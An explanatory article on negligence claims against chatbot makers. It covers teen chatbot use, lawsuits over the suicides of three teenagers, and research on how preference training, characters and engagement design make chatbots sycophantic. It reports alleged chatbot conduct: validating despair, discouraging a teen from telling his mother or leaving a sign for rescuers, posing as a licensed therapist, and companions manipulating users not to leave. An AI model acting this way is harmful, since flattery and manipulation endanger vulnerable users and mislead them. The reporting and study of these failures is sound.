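# Negligence as a source of AI harm: companion chatbots, teenagers and inadequate testing before release

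## Companion chatbots, their teenage users, and harm through negligence

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support, and these chatbots are often presented as named characters. One well-known example is Character.AI, a service on which users chat with invented or borrowed characters. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT handle many tasks, but some users treat them as companions too. Several teenagers have died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Their families allege that the makers released products with foreseeable failures that proper testing would have revealed. The makers deny this.

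The allegation is mostly negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take against a foreseeable harm. Much writing on the dangers of AI deals with criminals who use a system to do harm, or with systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. Negligence is more ordinary, because it only takes a company releasing a product without checking something it should have checked, and somebody getting hurt as a result.

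### How a chatbot produces a reply

Every current chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that developers fit to an enormous amount of text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. The program picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

A model with only this training will continue any text in the same manner, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on human preferences. People compare several replies to the same message and mark the one they like best, and the developers adjust the model to make similar replies more probable. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of the medical literature, Nagata, Hur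 and colleagues (2026) point out that this further training can push a model towards flattery and unwarranted agreement, because people tend to like replies that please them. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

Once a conversation starts, the chatbot's replies also depend on a system prompt and on memory. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the company (or, on some services, the character's creator) places before the user's first message, and the user normally can't see it. The same model will reply like a patient maths tutor under one system prompt and like a jealous boyfriend under another. The model retains nothing between replies, so the program gives it the conversation again each time, up to some maximum length. Many products also save notes on the user from earlier chats and add them to that text, so a teenager who mentioned a break-up in March may be asked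 about it in May.

This procedure does not establish who is typing. The text may contain clues that the user is fourteen, or in trouble, but how those clues affect the reply depends on the chatbot's training and on any safeguards the company has added, such as refusals, crisis messages, alerts to parents or age checks.

Companion chatbots and general assistants use the same underlying technology but differ in what the company builds around the model and how it presents the product. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, a study of how adolescents use the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, uses the term "social AI" only for systems designed mainly to meet social needs. Designers of companion chatbots aim to simulate attentiveness, memory and emotional continuity, according to *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, a paper on the regulation of these products.

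By that test ChatGPT is not a companion chatbot, but many young people ignore the distinction. The Jed Foundation, a US suicide-prevention charity, and the company Surgo Health surveyed a national sample of more than 1,300 Americans aged 13 to 24. Twelve per cent had used generative AI for their mental health, and 69% of those had used tools not meant for that purpose. A company that looks only at its own description of a product will therefore miss some of the ways people use it.

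### How many teenagers use them

For American teenagers, the most careful figures come from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. The most common uses were looking things up (57%) and schoolwork (54%). Far fewer had used a chatbot for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). The United States has a little over 20 million people of this age, so 12% is still roughly two and a half million. Parents know only part of this, since only about half said that their teenager used chatbots.

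Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have tried an AI chatbot or companion, according to a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, reported in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The group's own account, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), gives the share as 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% by the age of 13. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. These figures cover any use in free time, and much of it is probably more like using a search engine than talking to a friend. Only 15% of the younger users said they enjoyed it a lot.

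Other surveys give much higher figures for personal use. The Jed Foundation surveyed some 5,500 students, and OPB reported that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. That category is broad and would presumably include a 15-year-old in the same story who kept asking ChatGPT, before a chemistry test, whether his grades would survive. The students also came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the charity, according to its *JED releases preliminary research on how teens are using artificial intelligence* (2026), so they do not represent the country as a whole. Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* repeats an earlier Common Sense finding that 72% of teenagers have used AI companions and more than half use them regularly. That is hard to reconcile with Pew's 12% unless the two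 surveys asked about quite different things. Pew's narrower question is the safer guide to how many teenagers have gone to a chatbot for comfort, though its data are now a year old.

The largest recent source outside the United States is a Gallup study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The sample includes young adults, which is one reason the 33% is not directly comparable with Pew's numbers. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must also have had a human friend. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles with AI friends.

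A sizeable minority of teenage chatbot users often use chatbots for company. Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, surveyed about 2,850 users aged 13 to 17 in late 2025. The share who said they often or almost always used chatbots to socialise was 30% in the United States, 34% in Brazil and 13% in France, and the shares who used them to express thoughts and feelings were nearly the same. In the United States, 46% of boys saw a chatbot as a potential friend, compared with 33% of girls.

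### Why adolescents are more vulnerable, and foreseeably so

In a standard psychological account, people in their mid-teens take more risks than children or adults do because two brain systems mature at different times (Strang, Chein and Steinberg, 2013, *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking*). The system that handles reward and emotion is unusually sensitive in adolescence, while the system that restrains impulses, mainly in the lateral prefrontal cortex and connected regions, is still immature.

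*Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* reviews a behavioural study of more than 900 people aged 10 to 30, in which logical reasoning and memory reached adult levels by about 16, while self-control and thinking about the future continued to develop into the twenties. A study of 5,404 people in 11 countries had similar results and also found that resistance to peer influence grew with age. A 16-year-old may therefore reason as well as an adult but find it harder to stop using a phone late at night.

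This research concerns risk-taking, often in the company of other teenagers, and none of it involved chatbots. Applying it to chatbots requires assuming that a chatbot's approval affects an adolescent the way a friend's does. Nagata and colleagues think this is plausible, but they offer it as theory.

Other reasons for concern require less inference. According to the same review, mental disorders most often begin at around 14 and a half, and 62.5% begin before the age of 25. In a June 2025 advisory, the American Psychological Association also warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question the accuracy and intent of what a chatbot tells them. UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel in report calling for guardrails* (2025) summarises the advisory.

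In the survey by The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, 65% of respondents who had used AI for their mental health said they had nobody they trusted to confide in. The charity's school survey found that students who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, the psychologist who led that research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use worsens distress or distressed students seek out AI. This makes little difference to foreseeability, because in either case a company whose chatbot responds sympathetically at any hour should expect teenagers at risk to be over-represented among its users.

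Surveys from 2025 and 2026 cannot prove what a company knew, or should have known, when it released a product years earlier. But the research on adolescent development is much older than any of these products, and so is the knowledge that children give false ages online.

### Misuse, carelessness and knowing risk

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a chatbot every night for two months and describes growing despair. The chatbot's replies are warm and agreeable, but it never suggests talking to an adult. The child ends up in hospital. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about what kind of event it was.

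The company may attribute the harm to misuse, meaning a user's deliberate use of a product against its purpose or rules. Perhaps the child entered a false date of birth, or got past the chatbot's refusals by presenting dangerous questions as research for a story. The conversation logs and the terms of service are the evidence for misuse.

The family may say that the company was careless because it never tested how the model behaved after weeks of conversation with a despairing minor, and so did not know. They would argue that a reasonable company in that business would have tested this. The dispute then depends on the company's test records and on what other developers and researchers knew at the time.

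A more serious charge is that the people responsible for the release knew of the danger from test results or staff warnings and went ahead anyway, perhaps to meet a launch date. Lawyers call this recklessness, and in many American states it can lead to punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the company. Proof usually has to come from internal messages, which outsiders seldom see unless a court orders the company to hand them over.

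These explanations overlap. A false date of birth breaks the rules, but when nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used products of this kind, a company can plan for false dates of birth, and failing to plan for predictable misuse may itself be careless. As warnings accumulate, carelessness becomes closer to knowingly taking a risk, as when a company leaves a product untested after the first lawsuit. All three explanations may also be wrong. The company may have tested as well as anyone could have, or the child's illness may have run the same course without a chatbot.

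In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, a person who sues for negligence has to prove four things. A shop with a wet floor can illustrate them.

- **Duty:** the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure the claimant, as a shopkeeper has towards customers.
- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, as when the shopkeeper walks past a puddle by the door all morning and neither mops it up nor puts out a sign.
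- **Causation:** the breach led to the injury, which means that the customer would not have fallen on a dry floor and that a fall is the sort of harm one expects from a wet one.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises, such as a broken wrist, and more than a moment's fright.

The puddle example also illustrates the other two explanations. A customer who climbs over a barrier to slide on the wet tiles has misused the shop. If the shopkeeper hears that two people have already fallen and decides not to mop until closing time, the shopkeeper has knowingly accepted the risk.

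In chatbot cases, breach and causation require different evidence. A family might prove that a company's tests were poor and still lose if they cannot show that better tests would have changed what happened to their child.

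## Three deaths and what the court papers say

Most of what the public knows about how these teenagers used chatbots comes from complaints, the documents in which people who sue set out their allegations. Lawyers pick the messages that best support the case, and they may include claims that the family believes but cannot yet prove. A company can respond with its own version of the facts, or it can argue that the family has no legal case even if every allegation is true. The companies took quite different approaches in the cases of Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and Mathias Habib, so the three accounts are not equally well tested.

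### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, aged 14. He had been using Character.AI for role-play, in which the user and a character write a scene together. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, describes the character at the centre of the case as inspired by the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*.

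Garcia, who is a lawyer, later told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbots took the place of the real relationships in her son's life during his last months (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). She said his companion character engaged in sexual role-play with him, presented itself as a romantic partner, and posed as a psychotherapist, falsely claiming to have a licence. The last allegation could matter a great deal, because a 14-year-old who believes he is already talking to a therapist has less reason to look for one. Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group that represents the parents, adds that a character at least once urged him to stay loyal to it by keeping away from other women.

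Setzer told a chatbot character that he was having suicidal thoughts. According to his mother, Garcia, the chatbot never told him that he was talking to a machine and needed a person who could help, and the service had no way to alert an adult. His lawyers say the character repeatedly brought the conversation back to suicide. On his last night, he sent the character a message that Garcia reads as a statement of what he was about to do, and the reply was affectionate and encouraging. He died minutes later.

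Out of context, that last message could pass for romantic dialogue, and a model playing a lover would probably continue the romance. His earlier talk of suicide gave the words another meaning, which a safeguard that checked only the latest message could easily have missed.

Garcia's lawyers have reviewed further messages her son wrote in the minutes before his death, but she told the senators that Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, had claimed them as confidential trade secrets and that she could not see them.

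The company asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars it as it has barred similar claims against older media. A motion to dismiss takes the facts in the complaint as true for the sake of argument, so in filing one the company neither admitted those facts nor gave its own account of the conversations. The parties later agreed to settle, and no jury has decided whether Garcia's account is true.

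### Adam Raine

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old high-school student in California who at first used ChatGPT, a general assistant, for its intended purposes. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their revised suit, the *First Amended Complaint* (2025), dates his regular use from September 2024, when he was asking about geometry, chemical formulas and Spanish verbs. In October he used it to go over California's driving rules. He also asked whether a biochemistry degree could lead to a career in medicine.

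Late that autumn he asked ChatGPT why he felt lonely, anxious and bored but not sad. It explained emotional numbness and offered to keep talking. He told it that his dog and his grandmother had died, and that he lived mainly for his family. His parents object that it never suggested that he see a mental health professional. Taken alone, though, these early replies are much like what a kind friend might have written. In December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. According to the complaint, ChatGPT treated this as a common way for anxious people to feel in control.

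After that the warning signs were clear. From January 2025 he asked ChatGPT about suicide methods, and his parents allege that it gave him detailed information, sometimes along with crisis resources. On 10 March he asked whether it would consider him suicidal, and it answered that he was describing suicidal ideation, the clinical term for persistent thoughts of suicide. Between 22 March and 4 April he told it about four attempts and sent photographs of injuries. He died on 11 April.

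Some of ChatGPT's replies in those weeks were sensible. It once told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. When he said he meant to die that night, it gently suggested reaching out for help, and after two of the attempts it suggested medical attention. The parents complain that the conversation then carried on and that nobody else learned what he had written. They also allege that ChatGPT advised him on hiding an injury, discussed his plans approvingly and offered to help him write a letter to his parents.

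The exchanges about his mother are especially damaging if the complaint reports them fairly. Raine wrote that he had tried to let her notice an injury and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT replied with sympathy and told him that it saw him. Three days later, after he described a difficult talk with her about his mental health, it advised him that it was wise not to open up to her for now. He then wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to. This allegation bears directly on causation because he was proposing a way for another person to intervene.

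According to the complaint, his use had grown by then from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, and he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March. i24NEWS's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT played role in teen's suicide* gives five hours, based on an analysis of chat history that the family's lawyers had supplied to *The Washington Post*, so both figures come from the family's side.

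Other widely quoted figures show that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, six times as often. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because chatbots tend to write much longer messages than their users do, and messages that direct people to crisis support often contain the word. The American helpline that anyone in distress can call or text on 988 is called the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, so a chatbot that kept referring a user to it would also have a high count. The company's automated systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, which is better evidence of what the company could have known.

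The parents blame instructions that OpenAI gave the model. They allege that in May 2024 the company replaced a rule to refuse to discuss self-harm with guidance to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. The parents link the second change to the surge in Raine's use. The timing is consistent with this, but his condition was also worsening in those weeks, and he might have written far more under the old instructions too.

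### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

OpenAI gave its own version of the facts in November 2025. Its filing called the death a tragedy and argued that a full reading of the chat history shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal. The company made several factual points:

- ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
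- Raine told it that he had shown significant risk factors for several years before he ever used it, including recurring suicidal thoughts.
- He also told it that he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and that they had ignored him.

The company also argued that Raine broke its terms of use. According to Gizmodo, the rules in question require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid all users from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the product "in the very way it was programmed to act".

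Much of this is compatible with the complaint. The parents quote a message in which their son said he had had suicidal thoughts since he was about 11, and they acknowledge that some replies included crisis resources. A hundred referrals is a substantial number, but they came during several months of conversation that by the end ran to hundreds of messages a day. If ChatGPT recommended a helpline and then answered the dangerous question anyway, as the parents allege, the referral did little to protect him.

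Raine's long history of suicidal thoughts is OpenAI's best argument on causation, because it makes it more plausible that he would have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. It helps the company less on whether it took reasonable care, because Raine told ChatGPT about that history, and the longer and more serious it was, the more reason there was for caution.

The argument about terms of use attributes the harm to misuse. As for permission, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Raine was 16. As for bypassing safeguards, he did at one point say that he was asking for a fictional character, after ChatGPT had at first resisted. But the complaint also quotes an earlier reply in which ChatGPT suggested he might be asking for a piece of writing and offered to help if so. If that is right, ChatGPT had given him the excuse he later used.

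Outsiders cannot settle most of this because they have seen only extracts. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that need more context. The company filed the transcripts under seal, so the court can read them but the public can't. In December 2025 OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision on the rest. The family was evidently not trying to hide most of the record. Fuller transcripts could still make the chatbot's responses look better or worse, for instance by showing how often a referral interrupted a dangerous exchange and how often a dangerous exchange followed anyway.

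### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon who also used ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2026. His family's suit is the newest of the three. Tech Justice Law, which represents this family too, announced it on 16 October 2026. The group describes him as a healthy boy with no history of mental health problems and says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

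The most detailed published account of the complaint is a local news article, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Habib began using ChatGPT in 2023, when he was about 12, for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The suit traces a change in the conversations to his mention of a book on Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. ChatGPT then allegedly acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced bleak ideas about existence that he had not asked for. His father, Charbel Habib, says a few conversations over three months convinced his son that he could not live a good life.

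According to the suit, Habib told ChatGPT in late March 2026 that he was having suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should kill himself. The family alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and that it wrote admiringly of how ancient philosophers had died. On 22 April he told it that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it allegedly helped. The Lebanese broadcaster LBCI (2026) reported that the family accuses ChatGPT of failing to intervene although it knew he was a minor.

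The lawyers say the philosophical talk began "unprompted". Habib did bring up the book, so they must mean the dark turn that followed, and only the full logs can establish who led the conversation there. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Eudaimonia is Aristotle's term for a life well lived, and any long discussion of Greek ethics would use it often, so the count shows the subject of the conversations but little about their tone. A line Habib wrote on the back of one of his paintings is more suggestive, because it describes the flourishing mind suffering among people, which is close to the belief his father says he took from the chats.

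Habib's clean medical history is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Habib was 15, just past the age at which mental disorders most often begin, and a teenager can hide a first episode from everyone at home. Still, it may make it harder for OpenAI to argue, as it did about Raine, that the danger existed before the chatbot was involved.

In the group of California cases that Habib's family has joined, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would take it outside product liability law. This general argument, the company's only known answer, doesn't address what happened in Habib's conversations. In the Raine case, OpenAI responded to the factual claims three months after the suit was filed. For now, the Habib allegations are largely unanswered and should carry less weight than those about Raine.

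### Which failures recur

The families in all three cases describe a chatbot that went along with the user's state of mind. The character Setzer talked to kept up their romance, ChatGPT treated Raine's despair as understandable, and the chatbot in Habib's case allegedly offered a philosophy that fit the despair.

The cases differ more over isolation from family. Only the Raine complaint quotes advice to keep something from a parent. The demand for loyalty in Setzer's case also pulled him away from other people, but it expressed jealousy within a role-play and wasn't about whether to tell anyone about suicidal thoughts. The published accounts of Habib's case contain no comparable allegation.

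The chatbot's maker did not bring in another person in any of the three cases. Even if OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals for Raine is exact, each one left a suicidal 16-year-old to seek help himself. Setzer's mother says he was given no referrals at all.

Habib's conversations also took place later, in early 2026, months after OpenAI had announced new safety measures. After the Raines sued, the company announced parental controls and alerts to parents when a teenager may be in distress. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported that it had also promised stronger safeguards for long conversations. OpenAI can hardly say that it had no warning by the time of Habib's conversations, though the new measures may not have applied to his account.

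Making the model consistently refuse dangerous requests, the obvious remedy in the Raine case, would have done little for Habib, because his case does not centre on a request for dangerous information. According to his family, he was a bright boy who spent most of the three months discussing Stoicism with a chatbot. A filter that checked each message for forbidden content would have caught almost nothing until late March. To detect the problem earlier, a person or system would have had to notice where the whole conversation was heading.

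## How training and product design lead a chatbot to agree with a distressed user

A company can build a chatbot that goes along with a teenager's despair, like those the three families describe, without meaning to. Some causes lie in how developers train the model, and others in what they build around it, such as characters, memory and a friendly manner.

### Training on preferences

For reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect a large number of choices that human raters make between two replies. They fit a second model to these choices, called a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. They usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

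P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and the chance approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. The raters never state a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating raters' choices as the truth, since a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

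Suppose a teenager writes that all his friends secretly dislike him, and raters compare two replies. Both say that this sounds painful, but the first adds that he deserves better friends, while the second asks what happened and suggests that he may have misread them. If 60 out of 100 raters choose the first reply, which validates his belief, the gap in scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Their choice is understandable, because the validating reply may well seem kinder on a single reading.

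The developers then train the chatbot towards high-scoring replies while keeping it fairly close to its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised case of this training. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βR), where R is the reply's score and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In the example, the odds of a validating reply rise by a factor of 1.5^β. A model that started out validating the teenager half the time would do so 60% of the time if β is 1, 88% if β is 5 and 98% if β is 10. A mild preference among the raters can therefore lead the model to validate the teenager almost every time, even though 40% of the raters preferred the other reply.

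The example is invented, but raters do show this preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis of existing comparisons in which Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's views.

Training does not always have this effect, even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose they compare ten pairs of replies to the same message. In nine pairs the validating reply wins 60 to 40, and in the tenth, where it is plainly dangerous, it loses 99 to 1. In log-odds, each win adds 0.41 and the loss subtracts about 4.6, so the average gap is slightly negative and gentle training would make the model more candid. Raters who strongly reject a few dangerous replies can therefore outweigh their own mild preference for agreement, but only if the developers show them such replies.

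Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, so corrections usually scored higher. They then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

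The experiment used trivia questions, whose answers raters can look up. They can't look up whether life is pointless, so they have less reason to mark down a reply that agrees with a user who says it is. The bias is probably worse in such cases, but the experiment did not test them.

The researchers also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the reply. A thumbs-up button works this way. If a lonely user presses it, the company learns that the reply felt good at the time, but not whether it helped. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days.

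### How often chatbots take the user's side

When someone asks for personal advice, a chatbot's approval of what they have done or plan to do matters more than its agreement with a false statement, but is harder to measure. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

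A third set of 6,560 statements described harmful acts, including deception and self-harm. Excluding replies that took no clear position, the models endorsed 47% of them. This is an average over 20 kinds of harm, and the rate for self-harm may be much lower because companies pay special attention to it.

The same researchers then had 800 American adults discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot, for eight exchanges. Half of the chatbots took the participant's side and half did not. People who talked to the version that took their side rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to come back. A company that trained its next model on those ratings would be rewarding the replies that had distorted people's judgement.

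Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference may reflect how people react to criticism, because the other chatbot disapproved of what the participant had done. The participants were also adults, with an average age of 38, who were talking about quarrels, and researchers could not ethically run the same experiment on suicidal teenagers.

Training a model to sound kind can also make it agree with users more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the chatbot's side in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the result. The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions and on conspiracy theories were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. When the user's message expressed sadness, the gap grew to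 11.9 points. The warm models were also more likely to accept a false belief the user stated.

Retraining alone does not explain this, because two models that the researchers trained the same way to sound cold did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a test that only counted refusals would not have detected the change.

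Cheng and colleagues found that when the content of a sycophantic reply stayed the same, a warm tone made no difference to how far it swayed people. In the other study, training a model to be warm changed the content itself, so the two results are compatible. Both studies used models such as GPT-4o that companies have since replaced, so their percentages don't describe the chatbots of late 2026. The mechanism would still apply wherever developers train models on people's approval.

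### Characters

On a role-play service, the system prompt tells the model to play a character, such as a vampire, and to stay in the role. The model then produces what that character would probably say next, based largely on stories in its training data. Characters in stories answer despair with vows, tears or despair of their own, and very rarely suggest calling a helpline. If a user writes that nothing matters any more, it is reasonable for a model in character to treat the line as part of the scene. That interpretation is usually correct, because people do write gloomy fiction for fun.

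Preference training can make this worse. A user who is enjoying a story will probably rate a reply poorly if it interrupts the story to ask whether everything is all right. A company that wants its characters to break off the story when a user is in danger has to train them specifically to do so and accept some false alarms.

There is less experimental evidence on characters than on sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues produced some of the same errors just by telling two models in the system prompt to be warm, although the effect was weaker and less consistent than with training. The result suggests that describing a character as caring can affect more than its tone, but the experiment did not test fictional characters.

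### Memory and human-like language

A chatbot seems to know its users when it remembers earlier chats, and seems to care about them when it talks about its own feelings. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested both features in a trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same model. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed experiences of its own and acted as though it valued the relationship. They varied the strength of this behaviour by directly adjusting the model's internal calculations. They also randomised whether the chatbot could draw on earlier chats and whether the conversations were about personal matters or British politics.

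Compared with the distant versions, the friendly ones raised participants' sadness at parting by 6 points on a 100-point scale and their sense of being understood by 10. Attachment was highest with a moderately friendly chatbot, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level. Talking about personal matters raised reliance by almost 9 points. After a month, the friendly versions had not measurably improved emotional health or social connection. About 23% of all participants had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependence forming. They estimated that for every 11 people who had personal conversations with a friendly chatbot, one more would show this pattern.

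Memory made much less difference. Participants noticed it and saw the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, but most of the other effects were close to zero. People also felt that a friendly chatbot with no memory was tailoring its replies to them. This evidence suggests that a human-like manner contributes far more to attachment than memory does. However, the participants were adults who chatted for a few minutes, and the effects may differ for teenagers who chat for hours a day, as Raine's parents say he did.

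Memory may also do harm by making a chatbot more sycophantic. OpenAI reported that this had happened in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It might happen if a chatbot saved a note that a user feels worthless, and the note affected its replies weeks later, when the user only wanted help with an essay. The same note could also help a company recognise that the user is at risk.

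### Engagement and the goodbye study

Most companion apps make money from subscriptions, paid extras or advertising, so they usually earn more when people keep talking. The company's interest conflicts most clearly with the user's when the user wants to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), studied that moment on six apps. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers classified the companion's replies to that last message.

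| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Most often the companion objected that the user was leaving too soon. Companions also said they needed the user, or hinted at a secret they had yet to share. In about one in eight of the manipulative replies, the companion acted as though the user could not leave without permission, for instance by describing itself grabbing the user's arm. Such behavior is common in melodrama, so it may come from role-play as much as from any plan to keep users online.

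Flourish is a wellness app that belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Its clean record shows that a language model can simply say goodbye. But the other apps' sources of income don't explain the ranking well. Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, and Replika, which carried none, had more than twice that rate.

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When it said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Curiosity, rather than enjoyment, explained why they stayed. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas adds that people are poor at noticing this tactic, whereas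 guilt and coercion tend to put them on their guard.

An extra 82 seconds is not much. The experiment covered a single conversation, so it cannot show whether a teenager who hears such lines every night loses sleep or grows dependent.

The study left out ChatGPT and other general assistants. OpenAI says that before releasing an update, it tries the new version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings and "usage patterns". If heavier use counts in a version's favour, a more agreeable chatbot has an advantage, because Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to one. OpenAI has not said how much weight it gives to usage.

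### Did the companies want dependence?

The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 with features "intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency". It lists memory, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and a persistent push to keep the conversation going. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old Canadian web developer, died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother's suit, *Carrier v. OpenAI*, makes much the same allegation and adds that later updates let ChatGPT detect a user's mood and mirror it.

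The Carrier complaint does not fully fit that theory. It says that ChatGPT responded appropriately when Carrier mentioned suicidal thoughts in March 2024 and kept doing so for the rest of the year. GPT-4o became her default model in May. If these dates are right, GPT-4o behaved acceptably in the second half of 2024, and the trouble came with later updates or with changes in her own life, including a painful break-up in January 2025. That looks more like a product that got worse than one OpenAI built from the start to make people dependent.

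OpenAI describes the sycophancy as a mistake. In its first statement on the April 2025 update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had wanted a more intuitive and effective personality and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also notes that its written guidelines discourage sycophancy. OpenAI's account is plausible, because training on approval produces agreement whether or not anyone intends it. The company also quickly withdrew the update even though trial users had liked it, which supports its account. De Freitas's earlier research found that companion chatbots made people feel less lonely, so a company can have honest reasons to make a chatbot warm.

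Part of the complaints' case still holds. OpenAI chose to give ChatGPT a memory and a friendly personality, and has said it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the April update. But a company can choose a feature that increases attachment without wanting people to become dependent, and the experiments can't show whether OpenAI wanted that.

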